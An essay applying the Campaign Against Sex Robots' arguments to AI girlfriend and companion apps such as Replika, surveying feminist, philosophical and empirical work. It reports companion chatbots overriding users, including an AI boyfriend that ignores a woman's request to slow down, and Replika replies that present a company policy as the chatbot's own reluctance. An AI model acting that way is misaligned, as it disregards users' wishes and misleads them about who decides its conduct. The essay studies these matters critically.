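# The Campaign Against Sex Robots' arguments applied to AI companions and chatbot relationships

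## The Campaign Against Sex Robots and its turn to AI girlfriends

The Campaign Against Sex Robots is a feminist campaign against making humanlike machines for sexual use. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robotics at De Montfort University in Leicester, launched it in September 2015 with Erik Billing, a robotics researcher at the University of Skövde in Sweden. They used "sex robot" to mean a humanlike doll with some movement, speech or artificial intelligence. Very few people have owned one, but millions have talked to an AI companion, a chatbot used for an ongoing friendly, emotional or romantic relationship. Some are AI girlfriends, female romantic or sexual partners that users can usually customise and often pay for. Richardson now makes the same criticisms of these chatbots that she made of sex robots.

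The campaign began as a response to *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), in which the artificial intelligence researcher David Levy predicted that people would take robots as lovers. Huck's *You should probably stop having sex with robots* quotes him from an interview that year calling the development "inevitable". Levy used prostitution as a model for how it might work, drawing explicit parallels between paying a prostitute and buying a sex robot, and he suggested that the robots could reduce prostitution. Richardson accepted the parallel but drew the opposite conclusion in *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, a four-page paper of September 2015 that set out the case for a campaign. She argued that engineers should not model robot partners on a transaction in which the buyer may ignore what the seller feels.

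The campaign's founders made three claims. They held that sex robots objectify women by representing them as things, with no regard for their feelings, will or point of view. They also held that the robots copy the asymmetric relationship Richardson describes in prostitution, where only the buyer is a subject and only the buyer's needs and viewpoint count. Finally, they argued that the robots would reduce human empathy, which the campaign's website said "can only be developed by an experience of mutual relationship" (quoted by the philosopher John Danaher on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in November 2015). All three claims concern harm to people. Richardson told Vice, in *Academics Weigh in on the Ethics of Having Sex with Robots*, that she was not crediting the robots with feelings like ours, but was worried that the technology reinforces existing inequalities.

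The press took an immediate interest in the subject. Shortly after the launch, Malaysian authorities cancelled a conference on love and sex with robots that Levy was organising for that November, though Danaher thought it hard to claim that the campaign had caused the cancellation.

### A ban or a debate?

Press reports differed on what the campaign wanted done about sex robots. Turco-Williams (2015), in *Campaign launched to ban sex robots*, wrote in Dazed on 15 September that it sought to ban their development. Three days later Speed (2015), in *Should we ban sex robots?*, gave the same account in the New Statesman. Hsu, in *A Call to Ban Sex Robots*, wrote in Discover of a "blanket ban". Vice reported that, despite the early headlines, Richardson and Billing did not want to ban sex dolls entirely and hoped to start a debate among technologists. Huck then reported that Richardson was calling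 for an outright ban on robots developed for sex and ultimately wanted to abolish the whole sex trade.

Danaher traced the confusion about the campaign's aims to its own texts rather than to journalists. The campaign declared on its website that "an organized approach against the development of sex robots is necessary", but elsewhere on the same page it only encouraged computer scientists and roboticists to examine their consciences before supplying code or hardware. Richardson modelled the campaign on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which does seek a ban, yet she closed her paper by promising wider discussion of prostitution within robotics. Danaher laid out a spectrum from liberation through regulation to criminalisation and could not say where the campaign stood on it, except that it was clearly far from liberation. He suspected that the strong demand attracted publicity while the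 weak one was easier to defend. *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, a later chapter he wrote with Brian Earp and Anders Sandberg, repeats the complaint about unclear aims and also finds the ethical objections unpersuasive. Kate Devlin, a computer scientist then at Goldsmiths in London, told Vice that the campaign "reeks of moral panic" and ignored the possibility that designers might move beyond robotic women for straight men.

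Danaher also noticed that the 2015 paper objects to robots modelled on the relationship between prostitute and client, so a robot that embodied a more equal relationship might escape the objection. This gap matters more for chatbots than the proposed ban does, because a company that sells affection and conversation could argue that its product offers a more equal relationship. Richardson's later work tries to close the gap with what she calls I-you attachment, a mutual bond between human beings that she thinks no machine can enter.

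By March 2021 the campaign's aims were no longer ambiguous. In *Who's Afraid of Sex Robots?*, an interview with Richardson by FiLiA, a fellow women's rights organisation, the interviewer began with the campaign's goals, the first of which was to abolish sex robots in the form of women and girls. Richardson added that dolls without electronics should go too. The means remained vague. Asked whether the law should forbid development, production, marketing or purchase, she did not choose among the four, but talked about the cultural harm of the objects and about makers copying real people's faces. The campaign had been more definite about childlike dolls. According to De Montfort University's *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls*, the congressman who drafted the CREEPER Act of 2017, a US bill against such dolls, asked Richardson for written evidence. The House of Representatives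 passed the bill, but the Senate did not.

### From dolls to girlfriends

Conversation was part of the product before the campaign existed. The doll in the headlines of September 2015 was Roxxxy, made by the New Jersey company TrueCompanion. At an early demonstration, it played recorded phrases but could not turn its head or move its lips. Its maker, Douglas Hines, said in a report carried by SBS that "sex only goes so far" and that the owner then wants someone to talk to. In 2015 a company spokesperson told the BBC that owners would spend most of their time with the robot "socialising and interacting", and only a small part of it on sex. Speed, who reprinted the remark, thought these human touches might make the machines more dangerous, because a man who grows used to obedience from something half-human may start to expect it from people.

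In 2015, the nearest things to a sex robot were realistic dolls and computer games with a virtual girlfriend. Hsu asked why the campaign singled out robotics when the same argument about objectification applied to pornography, dating apps and romance games. He also asked whether a ban would cover a subservient humanoid that was not built for sex but that some customers would surely take as a companion. He meant these questions as objections to a ban, but they also foreshadowed the campaign's response over the following decade, which was to widen its target.

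Meanwhile, the doll company RealDoll was selling the personality of its talking robot, Harmony, separately as a $20 app, a small fraction of the robot's price. An interviewee in Hot Press described the app as a virtual girlfriend to carry around in one's pocket. Richardson told FiLiA that a sex robot is a sex doll plus technology. By that definition, the technology without the doll is very nearly an AI girlfriend.

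The campaign's own language moved in the same direction. The Campaign Against Sex Robots' *An Open Letter on the Dangers of Normalising Sex Dolls & Sex Robots* dates from 28 August 2018 at the latest, when a British blogger reposted a version of it (Howie's Corner's *Campaign Against Sex Robots* (2018)). Twenty-eight organisations, most of them women's groups and opponents of prostitution and pornography, signed the copy on the petition site Change.org. Their complaint is still about dolls with bodies, but they begin from the idea that people can form "relationships" with machines, object that sellers market the dolls as "companions", "girlfriends" or "wives", and connect weakening social ties with mental distress and isolation. They ask only for public consultations by the European Union and the UK Parliament, ahead of legislation.

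In 2021 the campaign changed its name to the Campaign Against Porn Robots because, as Richardson and Odlind (2022) argue in *Man-Made Women*, sex is a mutual act between human beings and nobody can have it with an object. They put "sex" in quotation marks before "robot" or "doll", and regard the product as a pornographic representation of a woman. The book is a collection of nine chapters by radical feminist writers, co-edited by Charlotta Odlind, who was the campaign's manager. It grew out of an online seminar in the summer of 2020 and the reading group that followed, whose members called themselves the Feminist Academy of Technology and Ethics. The group soon decided that other technologies involved dehumanisation similar to what they saw in sex robots, and added deepfakes, virtual pornography, the metaverse, surrogacy and "hologram girlfriends" to their remit.

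The new name made it easier to extend the campaign to chatbots, because pornography can consist of images or a voice and doesn't require a physical robot. But the name fits less well when a companion spends the evening asking about its user's day at work, which is not obviously pornographic. The campaign needs its other arguments, about one-sidedness and empathy, to object to that kind of companion.

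In *Sex Robots: The End of Love*, Richardson (2025) openly describes companion robots, AI girlfriends and sex dolls as "adjacent versions" of sex robots. She calls them all "our time's Trojan horse", a gift that will do irrevocable harm to human beings once they let it in. She concedes that hardly any sex robots were commercially available when she was writing, but asks readers to bear with her because there is no point in working out a response once it is too late.

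That is reasonable to say about a technology in its infancy, but it is odd in a book contracted seven years earlier and published for a campaign that was by then ten years old. Sex robots had barely arrived in those ten years, but AI girlfriends had, so extending the argument to them makes the book considerably more relevant. The extension strengthens the argument less, because the Trojan horse sentence, which begins "I want to argue", states a thesis about the whole family of technologies without showing that what is true of a doll is also true of a chatbot.

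The worry about machine companions is older than the campaign, so it would be unfair to treat chatbots as a late substitute for robots that failed to sell. Richardson did her doctoral fieldwork in the early 2000s among robot builders at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She had assumed that they were designing machines to relieve people of work, but found them making "socially interactive" robots and "companions". The discovery shocked her, she writes, and machines in relational roles have preoccupied her ever since. On her website, in *The Politics of Love*, she describes her subject as "relational substitutes" and sets them within property relations, her term for systems in which people and things are interchangeable. The Campaign Against Sex Robots' *our story* page likewise lists the danger of normalising relationships with machines first among the reasons for its founding, though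 this simplifies the history, because the 2015 paper is overwhelmingly about prostitution.

Others have also extended their criticism from sex robots to AI girlfriends, not always by drawing on Richardson. Nordic Model Now!, a British group that signed the open letter, held an event in February 2026 called "Porn tech: From 'sex' robots to AI girlfriends". Its policy adviser, a survivor of prostitution who appears under her first name, argued that robots won't refuse anything and that AI girlfriends will "equally be programmed to please" (Esther (2026), in *The threat ‘porn tech’ poses to our shared humanity*). She does not mention Richardson. Another signatory, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, called for the removal of Ani, a companion character that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its chatbot Grok in July 2025, and described the character as "childlike", according to Nadja's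 *AI companions* (2025). The groups' signatures on the same letter about dolls show common ground, but they don't establish that the later complaints about chatbots came from Richardson.

Reviewers of the 2025 book do engage with her directly. The feminist journalist Julie Bindel warmly recommends it (Bindel (2025), in *The disturbing allure of sex robots*). Caon (2026), in a review of *Sex Robots*, finds the case against pornography and prostitution powerful but questions whether some of its universal claims are too broad, given research on feminist and queer uses of pornography.

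### Replika and the AI girlfriend apps

Ellen Kaufman of the Kinsey Institute, a centre for research on sexuality, defines AI companions as personalised social chatbots that run on large language models and offer support on demand (Kaufman (2026)). Users of Replika, one of the best known, create a character and then confide in it, flirt with it or ask it for advice. In *Cuddling up to the computer*, a review of the sociologist James Muldoon's book *Love Machines*, Dear explains that the system predicts likely next words from patterns in vast quantities of text, and can build up a memory of the user's quirks with continued use. Companies have also added voice calls, three-dimensional avatars and pictures of the user and companion out together.

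The partner's looks are a large part of what customers choose on AI girlfriend sites, and operators compete on them. One operator, Daniel Keating, told DESIblitz that a good AI girlfriend has moles, freckles and slight asymmetries because these look more natural. Some sites let users pick the clothes, including school uniforms. The sites commonly make money from premium tiers, reserving features such as voice notes for users who pay.

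Replika reports more than 40 million users worldwide, but that figure doesn't show how many talk to a companion every day, or as a lover. The UK government's AI Security Institute provides a better guide to ordinary habits. It reported at the end of 2025 that a third of a sample of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support and social interaction, and nearly one in ten did so weekly. These figures cover far more than romantic relationships. Users include both women and men. Muldoon interviewed a man who was considering adopting children with his AI girlfriend, a middle-aged woman exploring her submissive desires with an AI partner, and young Chinese women who had designed their own AI boyfriends.

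These customers differ from the ones Richardson had in mind in 2015, and the product is somewhat different too. Her paper was about a body for sale, while an AI girlfriend has at most a picture of one, and users pay largely for conversation. Which of the campaign's three claims still hold for AI girlfriends?

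## Do AI girlfriends objectify women?

Richardson's claim that sex robots objectify women rests on a comparison with prostitution. Her 2015 paper quotes men who pay for sex, one of whom compared it to "renting a girlfriend or wife" chosen as if from a catalogue. Customers of AI girlfriend sites choose a partner in much the same way, but it is harder to say whether this similarity shows that the sites wrong women.

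### The prostitution analogy

Richardson did not lay out her argument in steps, so Danaher, Earp and Sandberg did it for her in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*:

1. Relations between prostitutes and clients are ethically problematic, particularly because the client objectifies the prostitute.
2. Developers are modelling relations between people and sex robots on those relations, so the two will share similar properties.
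3. Therefore, relations between people and sex robots will be ethically problematic.
4. Therefore, we ought to campaign against sex robots.

Like most arguments from analogy, this one is not formally valid, and its strength depends on how alike the two cases are. Applying it to AI girlfriends instead of sex robots leaves an obvious difference, because a prostitute is a person and a chatbot is a thing. A client who ignores a prostitute's feelings wrongs her, but a user who treats a chatbot as a thing is treating it as what it is and wrongs nobody directly. If AI girlfriends objectify women, it must be through some indirect effect on real women.

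Danaher, Earp and Sandberg thought Richardson had such a route in mind, because she wrote about people failing to recognise other humans as subjects. They therefore changed the premise about modelling to the claim that sex robots will reinforce what is bad about prostitution by encouraging people to treat one another with less empathy, which will worsen inequality between the sexes. Applied to AI girlfriends, the claim is that men who get used to a made-to-order woman will start to expect real women to be like her.

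Richardson offered little support for her prediction that artificial partners would make men treat women worse. She pointed out that pornography and sex dolls had not reduced prostitution. This is a fair answer to Levy, who hoped that robots would reduce it, but it does not support her prediction. The three philosophers noted that some studies link pornography to more sexual violence, some to less, and some to neither. They thought it was too early to tell whether sex robots would increase sexual violence or reduce it.

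In *Should society accept sex robots?*, Hancock (2020) describes how she came to reject the campaign's analogy with prostitution after working with the campaign. Her early research was on street prostitution, where she saw little empathy from clients. When she later studied women who worked indoors and online, she found that many clients wanted friendship, advice or emotional companionship, and that some webcam workers never met their clients. She concluded that nobody could sensibly compare sex workers with robots, because the work takes emotional skills that AI would struggle to match.

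Chatbots have since become much better at intimate conversation. Richardson's analogy with prostitution now fits better in one respect than it did in 2015, because an AI girlfriend is more like a webcam worker who sells attention through a screen than a street prostitute. But the analogy also supports her objection less, since the more a trade consists of talking to regular customers, the less it resembles the encounter she described, in which the buyer has no interest in the seller's point of view.

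In *Property, Personhood, and the End of Love*, Caon (2026) doubts Richardson's account of pornography. She cites research in which LGBTQ+ adolescents used pornography to learn about sex, and a content analysis that found more female sexual agency in queer feminist pornography than in mainstream pornography. She still accepts the case against sex robots, because their makers overwhelmingly copy mainstream heterosexual pornography, in which women are compliant and silent. Among AI girlfriends, this argument applies better to a site that sells pictures of a woman in a school uniform than to a Replika whose user mainly wants to talk about his divorce.

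### From a problem to a campaign

Even if AI girlfriends encourage some men to see women as products, it does not follow that we should campaign against them. Danaher, Earp and Sandberg observed that people often ignore the feelings of a massage therapist or a carpenter, and that we respond by trying to improve how customers behave, not by banning massage. They argued that a liberal society needs compelling reasons to prohibit a technology for personal use, but can regulate one for much weaker reasons. They also warned that enforcement could intrude on private life and harm sexual minorities most, as the regulation of pornography has done.

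One difference between prostitution and AI girlfriends favours the campaign. A ban on prostitution can hurt prostitutes by taking away a source of income or driving the trade underground, whereas a chatbot has no livelihood to lose. A ban on AI girlfriends would burden companies and users instead.

Kate Devlin shared some of Richardson's misgivings but opposed a ban. In a 2015 Goldsmiths essay, *In defence of sex machines*, she agreed that sexism in robot design was a problem that roboticists needed to discuss. But she called a machine a "blank slate" and thought that fear of a new technology was a reason to shape it. She also asked why a sex robot had to be male or female.

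In *Building better sex robots*, Danaher borrowed an approach from feminist pornographers, who responded to bad pornography by making better pornography. He proposed changing the technology's content, how it is made and the context in which people use it. An AI girlfriend company could follow him by offering less stereotyped characters, giving women a say in the design, and advertising its product as something other than an obedient substitute for a girlfriend.

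Customers may prefer the stereotype. Danaher admitted that feminist pornography had remained a niche and had not reformed the mainstream. He was more hopeful about sex robots because the public had started arguing about them before there was an established industry. AI girlfriend companies already have customers, so a reformer has to change a working business.

Redesign also appeals to some writers who draw on Richardson. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Automating Sexual Injustice*, cites Richardson's argument that female sex robots equate femininity with servitude, but she wants better robots, whereas Richardson wants none. Among other things, Bhardwaj demands that the robot refuse certain acts whatever the user orders, which auditors could check by trying to override the refusal. She is writing about machines with bodies, but the same test would be easy to run on a chatbot. Such refusals might stop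 users from practising coercion, but the character would still be a product, and some critics object to that in itself.

### Holdier and Weirich's speech act argument

Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, make the best case that AI romance apps objectify and subordinate women through what the apps communicate, whatever users go on to do. They cite Richardson's term "porn robots" but take their method from the philosopher Rae Langton, who argued in 1993 that pornography is speech that subordinates women. They also distinguish the apps from ordinary pornography, because some produce no erotic content and all give the user more control than a film does.

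The argument relies on speech act theory, which began with the philosopher J. L. Austin. He distinguished the act a speaker performs in saying something, such as promising or insulting, from the content of the words and their effects on listeners. Some of these acts deliver a verdict, as when a referee calls a player offside and the player then counts as offside. Others change what people are allowed to do, as when a parent sets a child's bedtime. Langton held that pornography does both, ranking women as inferior and giving men permission to treat them that way.

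Holdier and Weirich apply this to the whole framework of an app, including its settings, not just the chatbot's sentences. They start from two features. The first, which they call relational invulnerability, is that the user never risks romantic rejection, because the character is always available and interested. The second is that the company aims to keep the customer satisfied, so it lets him choose his partner's looks, personality and name. The app Anima, for instance, had sliders running from "shy" to "flirty" and from "ordinary" to "mysterious".

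They then compare these features with four marks of objectification listed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The partner exists for the user's purposes, and he can replace or delete her, decides what she is like, and in effect owns her. Holdier and Weirich concede that a chatbot has no autonomy to deny, but they think it matters that the chatbot plays the part of a girlfriend, because real girlfriends do have autonomy. They argue that the app ranks women as "non-player characters", the video game figures who exist only for the player's benefit, when it presents a partner with no will of her own as the ideal girlfriend. They also argue that inviting the user to adjust her permits him to treat romantic partners as things made to his specifications.

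The two philosophers argue that a company can communicate through a system that does not itself speak. A coloured light has no meaning on its own, for example, but a transport authority uses traffic lights to give drivers orders. Their argument therefore doesn't require calling the app a speaker, which may seem odd, and at least one of them doubts that a chatbot's output is speech at all. It also lets regulators hold the company responsible.

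The argument would also apply to a conscious AI girlfriend whom customers could still order and adjust. Klonschinski and Kühler (2021), in *Romantic Love Between Humans and AIs*, reach a similar conclusion from the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system. They grant for the sake of argument that the love could be mutual, but object that AI lovers usually fit the stereotype of the warm, caring woman, and that people program and buy them to satisfy the buyer's needs.

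Holdier and Weirich also do not assume that AI girlfriends make anyone more sexist. They compare the apps to racist propaganda, which wrongs the people it caricatures even if no viewer acts on it. This gives their argument an advantage over Richardson's, which depends on a prediction about what men will do.

An app may not have the authority to rank women or permit anything, just as a football fan who shouts "offside!" from the stands has not made a ruling. Holdier and Weirich suggest three ways apps might gain that authority. They may become so popular that they set the standard for dating. The main example is the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice, which had more than 660 million users by 2020, though Holdier and Weirich acknowledge that this figure probably includes people who used it for other things. Large technology companies may also give apps authority by backing them, as xAI arguably did when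 it added Ani to Grok. Finally, authority may come from users who go along with what an app communicates. If a dinner guest remarks that the yams are burnt and nobody objects, the others can then mention it too. Similarly, a user who moves the sliders accepts that he is allowed to control his partner.

The best reply is that by moving a slider he accepts only that he may adjust this character in this app. Accepting that he may adjust a woman is a further step. People who arrange marriages in a computer game do not claim a right to arrange their neighbours' marriages. Similarly, the remark about the yams changes only what the guests at that table may say. For their argument to apply to women in general, Holdier and Weirich need the apps to have the wider social authority, which they mostly present as something the apps might acquire. They even allow that a custom of treating the apps as games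 could stop the apps from licensing subordination.

The reply works less well when the seller talks about real women. In 2024 the makers of Orifice.AI, a chatbot attached to a box-shaped sex toy, advertised it as a replacement for "Modern Women". Users don't have to infer a message about women from the product's settings, because the makers stated one. The speech act argument is therefore stronger against particular designs and advertisements than against AI girlfriends in general, although Holdier and Weirich intend it to cover all of them. Their practical suggestions suit the narrower target fairly well. For example, they propose that TikTok could apply its existing rules against content that dehumanises people because of their sex, and against advertising for dating services that encourage transactional relationships.

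### What men say about their AI girlfriends

If users treat an AI girlfriend as a game character that has nothing to do with women, their conversations should reflect that. In *Ideal technologies, ideal women*, Depounti, Saukko and Natale (2022) studied a Reddit forum where about 30,000 members, mostly men, discussed their Replika girlfriends. They collected 110 popular posts from January to May 2021, averaging 25 comments each, and looked for recurring themes.

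The men talked about "training" their girlfriends, a word Replika's maker also used. They wanted a girlfriend who was sexy and nurturing and who shared their interest in video games. The avatars they posted were typically young, thin and white. But they did not want simple obedience. They complained when she repeated scripted lines, and they enjoyed it when she was sarcastic or seemed to have a mind of her own. Some disliked the personality traits the company sold, because they expected her to develop a personality through training.

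These men wanted their AI girlfriends to have a point of view, as long as they liked it, so they don't quite fit Richardson's picture of a buyer with no interest in the other's point of view. Depounti and colleagues interpret this as an old fantasy of male control with an appearance of independence added. That seems right about the training, but perhaps a little harsh on the men, most of whom said they had no girlfriend. Many also wrote that they were isolated and wanted tenderness more than sex.

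The forum posts give Holdier and Weirich some support against the reply about games, because members did not keep their Replikas and real women separate. They described the chatbots as scheming in the way they thought women were, compared a cold response from a chatbot to rejection by a real woman, and said they preferred bots to the women who had hurt them. The study cannot show whether the men learned these ideas from Replika or already held them. Popular posts are also better evidence of what a forum likes than of what its typical member thinks.

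This kind of talk worries some users. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 heavy chatbot users, 15 of whom used Replika. Three of the 15, two women and a non-binary person, feared that men's treatment of female Replikas would affect how they treat real women. One, a 40-year-old woman, said that men in the online communities made sexist jokes and talked about "using her, training her". She expected "really bad cultural effects" from giving a generation of men practice at this. She is well placed to report what men write in these forums, and her account agrees with the Reddit study, but she was predicting the effects on women and had not observed them.

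Neither study measured whether men became more sexist after they started using an AI girlfriend. Holdier and Weirich wrote that they lacked the data to say, and called for research. They also warned that the apps may attract men who are already misogynistic, in which case users could score higher on a test of sexism than other men even if the app had changed no one. A better study would record men's attitudes before they started using an app, follow them for some months and compare them with similar men who did not use one. Even this study might miss a loss that Holdier and Weirich think important, because a man with an AI girlfriend may never have the experience of discovering that a partner has ambitions of her own. Based on these studies, the claim that AI girlfriends make men more sexist is only a reasonable conjecture.

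### Women with AI boyfriends

Women use these products too, which complicates the argument. When Hancock complained that the campaign ignored male dolls, Caon could answer that male sex robots have hardly any market, but the same is not true of AI boyfriends. Women made up 43 per cent of the 101 Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed, although these users, recruited from forums and a paid panel, may not be typical. *Fast-food Intimacy* (Lai and Cheon, 2026) reports that most people who take up AI romance in China are women.

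If choosing and controlling an artificial partner objectifies women, then doing the same with a male partner should objectify men. Holdier and Weirich accept that an app could objectify men, but argue that AI girlfriends do more harm because they fit a long history of men controlling women. This is a fair answer, but their claim that the apps rank women in particular also assumes that most users are men, which looks doubtful in China, the home of Xiaoice.

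Women can also exercise the control that worries critics. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a 50-year-old woman who had fallen in love with her male Replika companion. She asked him whether he ought to recommend that she delete the app, and he answered that he wanted a week or two's holiday. Heartbroken, she begged him to forgive her, then erased the conversation from his memory. She could not have done that to a human boyfriend. But she plainly did not think of her companion as a mere instrument, and it would be strange to conclude from her story that she had come to think of men as things she could edit.

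Lai and Cheon found nearly the opposite problem on Soul, a Chinese social app with an AI boyfriend whose name they translate as "With-you". Between January and May 2025, they interviewed 16 users, 15 women and one gay man. They also analysed 56 of the character's posts, and one of the researchers kept a diary of her own conversations with him. Users liked his constant availability, but several were uncomfortable with how quickly he became intimate. He called one woman "baby" from the start. When another asked him to slow down, he said that he was her husband and asked why he couldn't express intimacy. The app displayed a bar showing how close the couple had become, which users could pay to fill faster.

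These women had relational invulnerability without much control, so the two do not always occur together, contrary to what Holdier and Weirich suppose. Lai and Cheon trace part of the discomfort to the "bossy CEO", a powerful, possessive and protective stock hero of East Asian romance. Many women enjoy him in fiction, but the interviewees found him unpleasant in conversation. In Richardson's analogy only the buyer's wishes count, but these women were the buyers and the character still overrode their wishes. A feminist can still object to the domineering role that the company wrote for him, but better design could correct that fault.

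## One-sided relationships and dependence on the company

A company could rewrite a domineering AI boyfriend so that it slows down when a user asks. Richardson would still object, because she thinks a relationship with a machine has only one person in it.

In her 2015 paper, Richardson argued that in prostitution "only the buyer of sex is attributed subjectivity" and the seller becomes a thing. The buyer may invent the seller's feelings as well as ignore them. In research Richardson quotes, men who paid for sex often switched from understanding a woman's situation to assuming she felt whatever they wanted her to feel.

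Richardson tends to treat the asymmetry and objectification claims as one, but they are different. Objectification concerns how people see and represent women, whereas asymmetry concerns whose needs count within a relationship. A poster, for example, can objectify women without offering anyone a relationship. The asymmetry claim also applies to many AI companions that don't portray women, such as those that play men or animals.

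The argument about one-sidedness also changes when applied to chatbots instead of prostitutes. Richardson thinks a chatbot has no point of view to ignore. That would make the relationship completely one-sided, but, as with objectification, any harm would have to fall on the user or on other people.

### Why Richardson thinks no machine can be a partner

Richardson's explanation starts from Martin Buber, the philosopher who wrote *I and Thou*. In Buber's I-It relation, a person uses the other as an instrument. In an I-Thou relation, the person meets the other as it is, and each affects the other. In *The human relationship in the ethics of robotics*, Richardson (2017) argued that the builders of "relational" machines, including chatbots, begin with a solitary I and so can only reproduce I-It.

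Richardson's 2025 book expands this into three ways of relating, as Caon's review explains. In one, the egocentric I, people are no longer distinguished from property, and others exist for a master's use. Richardson finds this pattern in Aristotle, who called the slave a living tool. In *Sex Robot Matters* (2017), an article for Technology and Society, she quotes him as saying that a slave belongs wholly to his master, while the master does not belong to the slave. An AI girlfriend fits this description rather well, since its user can rename or delete it and it has no claim on him.

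The "undifferentiated we" is a progressive reaction against such hierarchies. Its supporters stress that everything is connected, and they distrust sharp lines between kinds of being. Richardson's 2017 paper criticises Donna Haraway because her *Cyborg Manifesto* advocated dissolving the differences between humans, animals and artefacts. Richardson thinks this backfires, because once people stop insisting on the line between human and machine, a company can present its product as a friend or a lover.

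Richardson's alternative is I-you attachment, in which two people are vulnerable to each other and neither treats the other as an it. She argues that a machine can't take part because it is a commodity that never exists outside property relations. She leaves more room for attachment to animals because, although people buy and sell them, they also have lives of their own.

Richardson's point about property proves less than she wants. Slaves were property too, and she rightly insists that they were never tools, since they resisted. Being owned did not make them incapable of love. So it must be the lack of an inner life that rules out a chatbot as a partner. Richardson says that robots are not alive, conscious or sentient, whatever their manufacturers say, but she gives little argument for this. If she is right, her conclusion follows, because there is nobody there to be a partner.

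This does not yet show that talking to a chatbot does any harm. Richardson's evidence for harm in the 2017 paper comes mostly from childhood. She discusses stories of children who grew up among animals without learning to speak, though she admits that such stories are hard to verify and that a missionary reportedly made up one of the best known. She also cites Harry Harlow's experiments, in which he separated infant monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, a wire frame with a bottle and a frame covered in soft cloth. The monkeys fed from the wire mother but spent the rest of their time on the cloth one. When they later joined other monkeys, they were aggressive, distressed and unable to mate.

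The cloth mother in Harlow's experiment is a good image of a comforting substitute that isn't enough. Richardson says it seems reasonable to extend the lesson from infancy to the rest of life. Perhaps it is, but the experiment doesn't show this, because Harlow's monkeys had no real mother, whereas an adult who downloads Replika has usually had years of human care.

In a manifesto on her *Politics of Love* website, Richardson urges readers to reject technological substitutes for attachment, turn off their screens and spend more time with people in person. Caon wonders whether a single model of relationship can suit every culture.

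### Joanna Bryson on owning a partner

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson came to a similar view of Replika without citing Richardson. In her April 2023 blog post *Replika, and why AI ethics is a feminist issue*, she argued that partners are equals, so the idea of owning your partner makes sense only if your partner equally owns you. Replika users train and control a chatbot and then say they love it. Bryson thought that sincerely believing you can own a partner you love either harms you or is a sign of earlier damage.

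Richardson had criticised Bryson eight years before. In her 2010 chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson argued that people fully own robots and decide their goals, and that humanising robots dehumanises real people. In her 2015 paper, Richardson summarised this as the view that robots are mere appliances that people may treat as they wish. She replied that a sex robot could be harmful without being human, because the way people design and use it reflects how they treat one another. In *Sex Robot Matters* she added that Bryson's talk of slavery reproduced Aristotle's assumptions.

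This was a little unfair to Bryson, whose title was more provocative than her argument. In a 2016 update to *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explained that nobody should own a moral subject, a being we have obligations to for its own sake. She argued that people should not manufacture moral subjects, because they will own whatever they manufacture. She wants robots to remain appliances because a person owned by someone really would be a slave, so her 2010 and 2023 views are consistent.

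Bryson and Richardson agree that a machine can't be a partner. Richardson wants people to reject machine companions altogether, while Bryson hopes developers can make AI so obviously artificial that a change to a chatbot upsets users no more than a plot twist in a novel.

Bryson's argument also covers fewer users than Richardson's. It applies to a user who sincerely regards his chatbot as a partner and still expects to control it, but not to one who thinks of it as software and enjoys pretending otherwise, because he has no incoherent belief about owning anyone.

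### Can a one-sided attachment be good?

Some writers see little wrong with such attachments. Elyakim Kislev, a sociologist at the Hebrew University, regards people's feelings for robots, avatars and systems like Replika as largely a sign of progress, because they help people cope with loneliness, anxiety and depression. According to The Nation's review of his book, he thinks the remaining barrier is social acceptance. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott objects to a set of robotics principles that treat robot companions as toys for people who can't keep a pet. He thinks calling robots just tools obscures the possibility that they could also be companions.

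The defence is most convincing when the user knows what the system is. People grieve for characters in novels and talk to photographs of the dead, and we don't usually think worse of them for it. Nobody has deceived them, and they are not ignoring anyone's point of view. Richardson can reply that machines, unlike novels, replace other people, but that is a claim about consequences and needs evidence.

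Knowing that a chatbot has no feelings may not fully protect users, because they can still respond as if it did. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for this kind of automatic response, which conflicts with what a person believes.

The comparison with novels also fails because a chatbot company can change a user's companion, much as if a publisher could rewrite the heroine in a reader's own copy. Users need to know what the company can do as well as what the chatbot is. In *AI, intimacy, and the end of love*, the philosopher Nolen Gertz objects more broadly to looking only at the user. He points out that human relationships can also be fake or isolating, and that if only the user's happiness matters, we have no reason to interfere. He would rather ask about the harms to everyone else, including mass data extraction, hidden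 moderation work and the energy that data centres consume.

### Replika's change of February 2023

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, created a Replika chatbot that named itself Lily Rose. Over three years their friendship became a romance, and they designated themselves as married in the app. As Tong reported for Reuters in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), Lily Rose began to rebuff him in early February 2023. Replika had removed erotic role-play, and its chatbots now answered sexual suggestions with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with," which made the company's decision sound like the chatbot's own reluctance.

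Butterworth was devastated and called Lily Rose "a shell of her former self". Another user, Andrew McCarroll, said it was as if the company had lobotomised his Replika. According to Muldoon and Parke, some users were so distraught that Reddit moderators felt they had to post suicide prevention information.

People gave different reasons for the change. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, said that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards and limit the app to "PG-13 romance". She denied that the change had anything to do with investors or with Italy's data protection agency, which banned Replika that month over reports that minors and fragile people could reach sexual content. The Mozilla Foundation's privacy review, *Replika*, attributes the removal to complaints that the chatbots came on too strong and even turned abusive. Artem Rodichev, the company's former head of AI, told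 Reuters that the company had emphasized sexual role-play after finding that it sold subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex. In March it restored the feature, but only for existing users.

Richardson's model of prostitution has two parties, and the buyer holds the power. Butterworth was a buyer, and he had a great deal of power over Lily Rose, whose face he had chosen. But his relationship included a third party, the company, which controlled Lily Rose more completely than he did. His attachment to her also gave the company power over him, and he had no say in the update. In *replika your money or your wife* (2023), the blogger giovanh concluded "Never love a corporate entity", complaining that the company had told users to think of their companions as people and then mechanically prevented those companions from expressing love.

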